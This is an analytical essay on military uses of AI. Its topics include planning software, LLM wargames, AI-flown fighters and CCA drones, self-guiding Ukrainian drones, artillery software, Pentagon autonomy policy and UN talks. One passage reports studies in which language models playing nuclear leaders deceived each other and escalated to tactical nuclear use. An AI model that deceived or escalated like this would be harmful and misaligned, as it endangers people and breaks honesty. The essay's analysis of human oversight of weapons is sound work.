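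One proposal is to give different headquarters sections different software. Planners could use deterministic programs, which give the same answer each time for the same inputs, to work out how much time and fuel a brigade needs to reach its objective. This calculation takes a skilled planner several hours but could take software seconds. Under the proposal, planning and supply staffs would, for now, not use generative AI that drafts courses of action, because it may discourage new ideas. Any DASH tools that rely on generative AI would fall under this restriction.

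Separating calculation from judgement is sensible, but a deterministic program can still be consistently wrong. If somebody enters a road distance of 100 kilometres instead of 160, the program will give the same bad fuel estimate every time the staff runs it. But an officer can trace the mistake to a particular number, which is much harder with text from a language model.

Barry and Wilcox support their worry about drift with a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers. With generative AI, the workers' effort moved from gathering information to checking it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work. The same shift is plausible for military staffs, but the survey didn't measure the quality of decisions. The essay mentions tests of the neocentaur in War College classes and wargames but gives no results.

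### How an AI's first plan can mislead a staff

Wilcox and Metcalf later described two exercises from July 2025, both using Donovan. In the first exercise, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then more than a year old. A team planning for US Army forces in the Pacific had to start without AI. Once the players were allowed to use it, they immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked reasonable but needed resources the team did not have.

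The players discovered this about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf describe this as anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. This is worrying for a headquarters because the players had far more time than a Patriot crew and still took half an hour to notice a basic fault.

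The episode doesn't show how often this happens. The article describes no comparable team that planned without AI, and people anchor on a colleague's bad plan too. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but their advice takes little effort to follow. They advise planners to think about a problem before asking the AI, and to use some training time to learn how it fails. A staff could also have one officer list the available ships, aircraft and ammunition before anyone sees the AI's plan, and then check the plan against the list.

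### Language models in crisis games

In the other exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the AI considered Taiwan, though the lead instructor thought they should have.

The exercise shows that an AI adviser can share its users' blind spot, in which case its agreement is no reason for confidence. Wilcox and Metcalf take the omission as evidence that language models can't reason about situations without precedent, but that goes too far. The students also missed Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned, and a different question might have led the AI to raise it.

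In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in a crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose to give way or withdraw, though some reduced the violence. The models also tried to deceive each other, and threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

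The result about deadlines matters to anyone planning to use such a model in a headquarters. A staff might test a model in calm, open-ended exercises, find it cautious, and then use it in a crisis with an ultimatum about to expire, where it may behave differently. Researchers can easily check for this in simulated games by replaying the same crisis many times and changing a single condition.

The results of these games are much weaker evidence about what real governments would do. A model faces no real consequences if a city is destroyed in a game, and its training data includes a great deal of fiction about nuclear war. The designers also decide which moves are available and how the crisis begins. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers to compare the results with.

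In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how 214 national security experts and several language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they changed considerably when the scenario changed. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its choices. A headquarters that used such a model to predict what a particular enemy leader would do might therefore get the model's usual choices rather than that leader's likely ones.

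Neither study shows what a person would decide after hearing a model's advice. The War College students received an aggressive recommendation and ended up with a milder proposal, but they were one class in one exercise. A better experiment would give some teams an aggressive AI adviser, some a cautious one and some none, and measure how much their decisions differed.

### Whether AI can be confined to tactical tasks

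Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox would accept more machine direction in tactical units than among strategic leaders. James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that keeping AI mostly to tactical units would do little to contain its strategic effects. He starts from the "orient" step of Boyd's decision cycle, which draws on people's experience and culture. He thinks machine learning is poor at this in war, because it looks for patterns in past data and war keeps producing new situations.

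In his view, it will also become harder to tell a machine's prediction from a person's judgement. Suppose software at the front labels a column of trucks as missile carriers. The label goes up to a division, then to a regional headquarters, and reaches a head of government as a report that the enemy is moving missiles to the border. Software has then influenced the government's decision even though no AI advises it on strategy, so a rule limiting AI to tactical units would not prevent this influence.

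Johnson also uses Perrow's theory of accidents, which Scharre applied to autonomous weapons. A complex system needs people on the spot to deal with surprises, while one where failures spread quickly needs central control to stop them in time. Linked AI systems may be both complex and prone to fast-spreading failures. If one air-defence battery raises a false alarm that puts its neighbours on alert within seconds, only the local officer can see the aircraft and only headquarters can see the alert spreading.

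Tactical mistakes had strategic consequences long before AI, so the argument depends on AI making such consequences more likely. AI could do this by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose one attack in 10,000 hits something that could widen the war, such as a launcher carrying nuclear weapons. A force that makes 50 attacks a day has a 14 per cent chance of at least one such incident in 30 days. With AI it might make 1,000 attacks a day, and the chance would rise to 95 per cent even if each attack were as safe as before. To keep the risk at 14 per cent, each attack would have to be 20 times less likely to cause such an incident.

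The same example shows that restrictions can work, which Johnson understates in his conclusion. A limit of 50 AI-assisted attacks a day would bring the risk back to 14 per cent, and a ban on such attacks near nuclear forces might lower it further. Both rules apply to tactical units, but they are based on how serious a mistake would be, not on the rank of the officer who makes it. Johnson's article is theoretical and doesn't test such rules.

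The Patriot accidents of 2003 also count against a strong version of the argument, since the alliance held together and the campaign continued. An attack on an enemy's nuclear launcher would be much harder to contain, because the enemy might have only minutes to decide whether it was a mistake. A ban on attacks near nuclear forces is most useful in that case, but works only if the headquarters knows where those forces are. An enemy that hides its nuclear launchers among conventional ones could unintentionally make the ban ineffective.

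## AI in combat units: aircraft, drones and targeting

Pilots and gun crews have little time to check what software proposes, so people in combat units have to make more of their decisions before the weapon leaves the ground.

### One attack from launch to impact

In a hypothetical attack by a single armed drone, an officer sets limits before launch on the search area, type of target and time, for example enemy artillery in one valley for the next 30 minutes. Later, a person or the software picks out a particular gun. A person may then have to approve the attack. Finally the drone dives, and somebody may or may not still be able to call it off.

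The limits set before launch matter most when nobody can check the drone's decisions afterwards. Suppose the software would mistake a certain civilian truck for a gun, and such a truck crosses the valley once every ten hours on average. A drone with a 30-minute limit has about a 5 per cent chance of meeting one, and a drone with a three-hour limit about 26 per cent. An officer who can't watch the drone can still lower the risk by shortening the flight, although the drone will then find fewer guns.

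Selecting a target is different from approving one. A pilot who finds a gun in the camera image and marks it has formed her own judgement. If the software marks the gun for her to confirm, she starts from its output, and automation bias can affect her judgement. The log may show a human approval in both cases.

An operator's ability to stop an attack in the last seconds depends on the weapon and the radio link. Armies put jammers close to whatever they want to protect, so the link is most likely to fail as the drone approaches its target. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, because it makes weapons that need a link useless. But the group also points out that nobody can recall an autonomous weapon when the link is jammed, which is a reason not to let it kill without human involvement.

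### The X-62A: software that flies a fighter

The most advanced American centaur project is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed fighter whose pilot gives it orders. Some of the research behind such aircraft used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments.

In 2023, under a DARPA programme, AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ* reports 21 test flights, in which the two jets came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of roughly 1,900 kilometres an hour. Flying head-on, they would close that gap in just over a second. A test pilot on board the X-62A could switch off the AI at any time, but in a head-on pass would have had to do so before a mistake became obvious.

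A year later, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in an AI-controlled F-16 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride was a public show of confidence that provided little data.

Experimental aircraft of this kind usually receive simulated sensor data, because real data are noisy and incomplete. In a newer series of tests, described in New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, the AI used a real infrared sensor to track a crewed T-38 jet and steer towards it. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI to replace* dates the flights to April 2026.

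Lockheed Martin made both the sensor and the AI. In its *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an executive claims that the AI worked "effectively and reliably", but the company does not say how many attempts failed. Even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of about one in ten. The AI also had only to fly into position behind a known target, a T-38, and did not have to judge whether it was hostile.

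The X-62A carried a safety pilot who could switch off the AI from the cockpit, so an enemy could not have jammed that order. A CCA has no pilot aboard, so every order to stop has to travel by radio, which an enemy could jam.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A CCA, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a missile for the first time in July 2026. According to the company's account in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), the aircraft's software received a target track (data on an object's position and movement), an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile.

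Anduril's statement did not say where the track came from or who had identified the object as hostile. La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026) renders the statement as saying that the software "spotted" the target. Software that finds its own targets does part of the identification, whereas software that receives a track can rely on an identification somebody else has made. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Anduril's English wording, which is that the software "ingested" the track, so the software probably received the track rather than finding the target itself.

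The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that these aircraft will not use weapons by themselves and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. General Dale White says in the same statement that the tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves one target and the software works out when and how to fire. But as with task orders in Mosaic Warfare, who chooses the target depends on how broad the parameters are. A pilot who tells the software to "fire at this aircraft once it is in range" has chosen the target, while "fire at anything that crosses this line" leaves that choice to the software. The statement gives no examples of parameters, so it is hard to tell how much the promise rules out.

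A pilot can supervise some of a drone's actions more loosely than others. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes a 2025 demonstration in which an F-22 pilot controlled a drone "on the loop", stepping in only when necessary. This is a sensible way to manage the drone's flying, even if the pilot has to approve each missile launch.

The pilot's last dependable chance to stop the attack is before releasing the missile, because the missile steers with its own radar in the last part of its flight. Some versions of the AIM-120 can reach targets more than 100 kilometres away. At an average speed of one kilometre per second, a 100-kilometre flight would take 100 seconds, and an airliner could travel about 25 kilometres in that time.

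Jamming is a bigger problem for the Air Force's promise that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone in simulated* lists electronic interference and lost communications among the conditions the Air Force still needs to test. If the link fails before the pilot approves a target, the aircraft should hold fire. It may still be useful as a decoy or jammer, roles that wargamers often gave CCAs, according to Ryseff. The case is harder if the link fails after approval but before the weapon is released, because under Scharre's fail-safe rule the aircraft could still attack, even if the pilot had just learned that the target was friendly.

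The published results are about whether the equipment works:

| Test | What happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Fired an inert missile at a target that existed only as data | Whether it would have hit a real aircraft |
| F-22 directs a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | The drone turned broad commands into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | Which tasks it performed, and how often it misread a command |
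| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | Fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay | How it would perform if an enemy jammed its link |

The first row comes from Stassis (2026), *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, the second from Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* and the third from Rogoway (2026), *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*. All three articles rely on information from the Air Force or the manufacturers. Before both missile shots, the Air Force flew the aircraft with inert weapons to check that they carried out operators' commands precisely. It has not published the error rates.

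Australia's MQ-28 drone destroyed a real airborne target in December 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The same article reports that a YFQ-42A crashed in the Californian desert, which led to a pause in its flight tests.

The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June 2026 but had not chosen the main supplier of the software that will fly them. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that three companies are competing first and that the Air Force will name a main supplier by summer 2027. It also reports that the design lets the Air Force move software from one aircraft to another, which avoids dependence on a single company. But two programs can respond differently to the same command, so a pilot who has learned when one program makes mistakes may have to learn again after a change of supplier.

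### How many aircraft one person can supervise

The F-22 pilot in the October test directed one drone. The Air Force wants 500 CCAs by 2032 and eventually about 1,000. In 2025, New Atlas described a plan to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 crewed fighters, which would give each pilot two.

A simple formula gives a rough upper limit. If a vehicle can run unattended for a time *T* and then needs a person's attention for a time *A*, one person can supervise about

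*N* = *T*/*A* + 1

vehicles. With *T* = 100 seconds and *A* = 20 seconds, the answer is six. While the first vehicle runs by itself for 100 seconds, the operator can attend to five others for 20 seconds each, and then return to the first just as it needs attention again. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number "fan-out" in 2003.

The formula assumes that the vehicles need attention one at a time. In a fight, several are likely to need it together, because the same enemy attack or jammer affects them all. If all six need attention at once, the last one waits 100 seconds. That hardly matters if the vehicle needs a new patrol area, but it is too long if the vehicle is following a target that will disappear in 30 seconds.

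Waiting is a problem even without such a crisis. A standard queueing model assumes that vehicles call at random times and need varying amounts of attention, here with the same averages of 100 and 20 seconds. In this model, a call waits an average of about 28 seconds before the operator looks at it when there are six vehicles, and about 8 seconds when there are three.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, and her colleagues later corrected the formula by adding the waiting time to the attention time. In this example, the average wait with four vehicles is about 13 seconds, and 100/(20 + 13) + 1 is also about four. The correction reduces the answer from six vehicles to four.

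The formula also assumes that the operator has nothing else to do, but a fighter pilot has to fly and watch for enemies. If that takes half the pilot's attention, a 20-second job takes 40 seconds, and the basic formula gives 100/40 + 1 = 3.5, or three drones in practice. An early test had an F-22 pilot control a drone with a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* reports that a General Atomics executive admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. A test in February 2026 replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22. A better display of this kind raises *N* by reducing *A*.

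Careless checking also reduces *A*. According to the formula, an operator who spends 10 seconds on each vehicle instead of 20 can supervise eleven, whether the operator is faster because the screen is clearer or because they no longer look at the target. Exercises with hidden faults would show the difference, provided they test operators during the busiest minutes.

### Ukrainian drones that steer themselves at the end

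Ukrainian crews attack vehicles and positions with small explosive drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Because the radio link often fails near the target, some drones carry a computer for the final approach. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the computer tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.

The crew's orders set the area and the kind of target before launch. The pilot then finds a particular vehicle on the video feed and marks it, which both selects the target and approves the attack. The pilot can usually still steer the drone away while the link holds, but if the enemy jams the link, the drone continues on its own.

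When jamming cuts the link between a self-guiding drone and its pilot, the drone continues its attack and the pilot can no longer intervene. A drone without this guidance will probably miss or crash, so jamming stops the attack even if the drone was heading for the wrong target.

A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to arrive. In the Kosovo case described earlier, the American crew recognised a church only 12 seconds before impact, when the picture became clearer. A drone pilot who lost the link at 500 metres would not see that clearer picture. The image-tracking software would not help, because it only follows a shape. It can also lose that shape in smoke or switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

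The best-known performance figures come from Kateryna Bondar, who studied Ukraine's military AI for CSIS in 2025. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so that a crew needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a crew would need an average of between six and seven drones per hit at a 15 per cent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

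Unlike the companies that advertise similar gains, Bondar does not sell the equipment, but her figures are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial. Crews choose when to use the guidance and may favor clear days and easy targets. A controlled trial would send the same drones against the same targets under the same jamming, with the guidance on for half of them. The figures are from 2025, and both sides change their jammers and drones often.

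A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the pilot chose the right target. If pilots mark the wrong vehicle one time in twenty, 100 drones with a 15 per cent hit rate will hit 0.75 wrong vehicles on average, and with a 75 per cent hit rate they will hit 3.75. The share of hits that are mistakes stays the same, but a force that launches the same number of drones will hit five times as many wrong vehicles.

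Both sides also counter jamming without self-guidance, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre through which the pilot sees and steers until impact. Radio jammers don't affect the fibre, but the fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. An army that chooses self-guidance for these reasons gives up some human control in exchange for range and convenience, and it can decide case by case. The last few seconds of human control add little when the target is a lone tank in an open field, but matter much more when it is a vehicle parked in a village.

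This arrangement is still a centaur, because a person picks the target and the machine does the precise steering. Like an older homing missile, the weapon finishes the attack alone. It would become a different kind of weapon if its software could look for a new target after losing the first, because no person would have chosen what it hit.

### GIS Arta and Ukraine's artillery

GIS Arta is Ukrainian software that matches guns to targets. Drone crews and other observers send in coordinates, and the software works out which guns are within range and free to fire. Journalists have compared it to a ride-hailing app, and Clark and colleagues made the same comparison for the control system in Mosaic Warfare.

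Several people share the human decisions. Commanders decide beforehand where the guns may fire and which targets come first. An observer finds the target and reports it. The software proposes a gun, an officer can approve or refuse the mission, and a crew loads and fires. A shell takes roughly a minute to reach a target 20 kilometres away, and nobody can recall it. An observer who sees a mistake can, however, ask the crew to hold the next round.

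This makes the system hard to classify from any one person's role. The gun crew receives coordinates and cannot see the target, much like the rocket crew in the earlier minotaur example. But with GIS Arta, a human observer chose the target, and the software only assigned the gun.

GIS Arta is therefore closest to Mosaic Warfare, though it covers only one part of the concept, matching units to tasks. It does not design a whole operation or offer a commander several plans. It could become a minotaur if an army let software also find the targets and send the orders, or more gradually if officers stopped reading the missions they approve.

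*The Times* of London reported in May 2022 that the software cut the time from finding a target to firing from 20 minutes to about one. The newspaper also linked the software to the destruction of a Russian force trying to cross the Siverskyi Donets river. The 20-minute figure comes from the Ukrainian side, and there is no comparable battle fought without the software. An army stuck at a river crossing is also an unusually good target for artillery. The software plausibly saves a lot of time, since officers no longer have to call one battery after another to find a free gun, but this evidence doesn't show how much it contributed to the Russian force's destruction.

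The time saved can also make it harder for the observer to stop a mistake. The observer is the person most likely to notice that a supposed ammunition truck is carrying civilians, but the gun crew fires. When an attack took 20 minutes to arrange, the observer had plenty of time to send the crew a correction. If it takes one minute, the crew may fire before the correction arrives. One remedy is to give the observer a direct way to cancel the mission, so that a correction reaches the crew as quickly as the order did.

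If jamming cuts the GIS Arta network, observers and batteries can go back to radio or telephone and choose the guns themselves. This is slow, but it returns decisions to people, provided they have kept in practice.

False satellite-navigation signals are more dangerous because the equipment still appears to work. If they make a drone report its position 300 metres too far east, its target coordinates may be wrong by the same distance. The software will still assign a gun just as quickly, and the gun crew can't detect the error from the coordinates alone. The observer can catch it by checking the coordinates against a road junction or river bend visible in the drone's picture, but only if the procedure allows time for this before the gun fires.

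## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on weapons that can act by themselves. It covers in some detail how the armed forces develop, test and approve such weapons, but gives commanders much less guidance on when to use them. It also does not cover most software that only recommends targets or plans, including much of the software Mosaic Warfare would depend on.

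### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is mainly a design requirement, so a weapon can meet it by giving people the chance to use their judgement, whether or not they do. A separate provision requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and obey the laws of war.

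The directive does not define "appropriate", and the US government told a UN meeting in 2018 that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. The standard is therefore different from having a human in the loop. An operator who approves a strike every two seconds is in the loop but may exercise almost no judgement. Now suppose an officer studies a valley, confirms that civilians have left, and releases a drone that may attack artillery there for the next 30 minutes. No human is in the loop for the attack itself, but the Pentagon could still find that the officer exercised appropriate judgement.

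Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph (Deveraux, 2026), calls the policy "highly restrictive" on development because approval passes through several undersecretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator.

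Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised guns that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. C-RAM would therefore be exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review when the need is urgent. The 2023 revision added a flowchart to help officials work out what their project needs and a working group to advise them, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

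Outsiders cannot easily tell what "appropriate" has meant in practice. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since asked for more information. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* summarises a section of the 2026 defence act on notifying Congress of waivers.

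### Software that only recommends

The directive applies to weapon systems, such as a drone that picks and attacks a target. It generally does not cover a program that shows an officer a list of possible targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, as "a non-lethal application with lethal implications".

According to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, which relays the *Washington Post*, American forces used Claude, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers dividing the work round the clock could have spent almost half an hour checking each target, while two would have had less than three minutes. Without knowing how many people reviewed the targets, we can tell little from the total about how carefully they checked.

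The control system in Mosaic Warfare would probably fall outside the directive for the same reason, as long as it only proposes plans. A minotaur team might also fall outside it. If software sends coordinates to a crew and the crew fires an ordinary rocket launcher, the launcher is not an autonomous weapon, even though a machine chose the target. The laws of war and rules of engagement still apply, but the directive does not require senior review of the software.

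CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) proposes closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would help with the problem, described earlier, that human approval of a strike can come too late. It is hard to decide which software to include, because a digital map also influences what people attack, and a review that covered every map would soon become a formality. A narrower rule could cover only software that selects or ranks targets.

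### Whether the directive changed in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by the White House on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. There was no sign of a published update by late November, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised military targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that current practice keeps a human in the loop, and it predicts systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that clear ethical guidelines are needed but does not provide them. A Pentagon official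 told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the passages on greater autonomy are about the future.

Trump's memorandum gives few clues about what a new directive would contain. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. A strict reading would rule out software that issues orders on its own authority, which includes most minotaurs. But an army could argue that a general switched the software on and that every order it sends is legally the general's. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the obligations it lists are about free speech, surveillance and privacy. It does not discuss who is responsible for a strike on the wrong target.

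### Two proposals for when people must decide

Deveraux thinks the Pentagon has rules for developing autonomous weapons but too few for using them. He thinks the argument about loops has made this worse by focusing on the last moments of a strike. He wants the Pentagon to define appropriate judgement across the whole engagement, starting with the training of the people who plan it.

Under Deveraux's framework, staffs would need a certificate in planning with these weapons. A commander could then release one after the same kind of legal planning process used for other destructive munitions. Deveraux warns against reserving that power for very senior officers. A checklist would require planners to set limits for each mission, such as which targets the weapon may attack. If something went wrong, the unit would have to report and investigate it, and the findings might go into a shared database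 like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation accidents.

Much of this is sensible, especially for weapons that lose their radio link near the target. An inspector can examine the planning afterwards, whereas "appropriate judgment" is vague. But Deveraux goes too far in claiming that humans are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission and choose where to use it. By that standard, every weapon ever launched was under human control. An officer can be fully responsible for releasing a drone and still have no way to stop it if a bus arrives at the target.

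Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses instead on safeguards before an attack. Its proposed law, which includes the five-second minimum for a human decision described earlier, would require human approval by default and allow full autonomy only as an exception for a particular mission. The group also wants companies to be certified before they win a contract. They would have to disclose how they tested a system, what data they trained it on, how it is known to fail and what it is suitable for.

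The two proposals conflict over a drone that will probably lose its communications link. Deveraux would let a trained commander launch it within planned limits, while the proposed law would require a waiver. If jamming is common, commanders might request waivers for most missions, but Congress would at least know how often they did.

On other points they depend on each other. A certified planner cannot set good limits without knowing that the software confuses certain vehicles, and the certification would give her that information. The group argues that Congress should act soon, because it is much harder to insist on changes once units rely on a system. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress on rules in mid-2026, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

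### The dispute with AI suppliers

A company that sells AI to the military can also try to limit by contract how the AI is used. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, insisted that the military be able to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful.

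Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued, and the dispute was still unresolved in June 2026. It is unclear how much the courts had settled by late November.

The June memorandum sided with the Pentagon. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a legal analysis, interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, but the text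 refers to a repeated pattern of conduct, so it might not apply to a company that asks for one limit and accepts a refusal.

The Pentagon has a good argument against letting suppliers switch systems off, since disabling software during a battle might get soldiers killed. It can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. A limit agreed before the sale is less dangerous, because the military knows about it and can buy something else. The developer may also know better than anyone how its model fails. "Lawful" is a weak limit because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons in general.

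Even if Anthropic had won the assurance it wanted, targeting might have changed little, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not prevent the military from using the same model to suggest targets that people then approve.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. An expert group had drafted "elements for an instrument", and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on members to use them as the basis for a year of treaty negotiations.

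The American and Russian delegations had already weakened the draft at the end of the September talks by having several safeguards removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays the *Washington Post*. One safeguard would have required a human to verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Others would have required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably". The Pentagon's own directive has similar testing standards, so the United States may have objected to accepting them internationally, where other governments could use them to judge American operations.

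The November conference in Geneva ended on the 21st with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the idea. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, and that some observers now want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention.

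Talks elsewhere could produce a stronger treaty because no single country could block it, but the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons might then refuse to join. The treaty could still influence them, as the ban on anti-personnel mines has somewhat influenced countries outside it. It would not oblige them to have a person check a target.

### One wrongful strike under three arrangements

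Suppose a timber lorry stops in a valley where an army is hunting a missile launcher. Software mistakes the lorry for the launcher, and a strike kills the driver and two loggers.

In the developer's tests, the software labelled 980 of 1,000 images correctly. It labelled four of the 50 images of timber lorries as launchers, an error rate of 8 per cent. The developer put that error rate in an appendix, but the official who approved the software read only the summary, which gave an accuracy of 98 per cent. The commander had received an intelligence report that loggers were working in the valley.

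| | Mosaic | Centaur | Minotaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commander** | Knew about the loggers and approved a plan showing a launcher symbol. Could have asked for a picture. | Knew about the loggers. Could have warned the pilot. | Knew about the loggers and let software send the orders. Could have put the logging road off limits. |
| **Operator** | Missile crew had only coordinates. Could have asked for confirmation. | Pilot saw the vehicle on camera for ten seconds. Could have withheld approval. | Rocket crew had only coordinates. Could have refused, but another crew might have fired. |
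| **Developer** | Knew about the lorry errors. Could have shown an image with each plan. | Knew about the lorry errors. Could have warned the pilot on screen. | Knew about the lorry errors. Could have made the software hold such targets for review. |
| **Approving official** | Knew only the overall accuracy. Could have asked for results by vehicle type. | Knew only the overall accuracy. Could have required training with lorries. | Knew only the overall accuracy. Could have refused to let the software order strikes. |

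In the centaur team, the pilot had the last and best chance to prevent the deaths. If the camera clearly showed logs, she carries much of the blame. If it showed only a long shape under trees, and nobody had told her about loggers or lorries, most of the blame belongs to the people who had that information and didn't pass it on. An investigation may still focus on her because her approval was recorded. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure in a system they had little control over.

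The mosaic commander is in a different position because she knew about the loggers but never saw the vehicle. Her mistake was to approve a strike on a symbol when she had a reason to ask for a picture. The missile crew did little wrong, unless crews in that army normally ask for confirmation.

Under the minotaur arrangement, nobody who could have stopped the attack saw the target, including the crew, who could have refused to carry it out. Responsibility therefore shifts to earlier decisions, above all the decision to let the software order strikes without a human check. The people who made that decision may be hard to punish, because war crimes law generally requires intent or recklessness, and an honest mistake is usually not a crime. Commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but software cannot commit a crime.

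The government that ordered the strike can still owe an explanation or compensation. A mishap database like the one Deveraux proposes would also help, whoever was to blame, because other units could learn about the lorry problem before they repeated the mistake.

### Whether a machine may command soldiers

Sparrow and Henschke also consider whether it would be wrong for software to direct soldiers. One objection comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. An officer who orders a platoon to hold a bridge can understand what she is asking, and she may have to face her soldiers' families afterwards. Software does neither, and it processes the platoon as just another quantity in a calculation.

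A defender of machine command can reply that a human general may also know the platoon only as a symbol on a map, and that people chose the software and the aim it serves. This reply is stronger if an officer still reviews the orders that put soldiers in the most danger, because a person has considered what those soldiers are being ordered to do.

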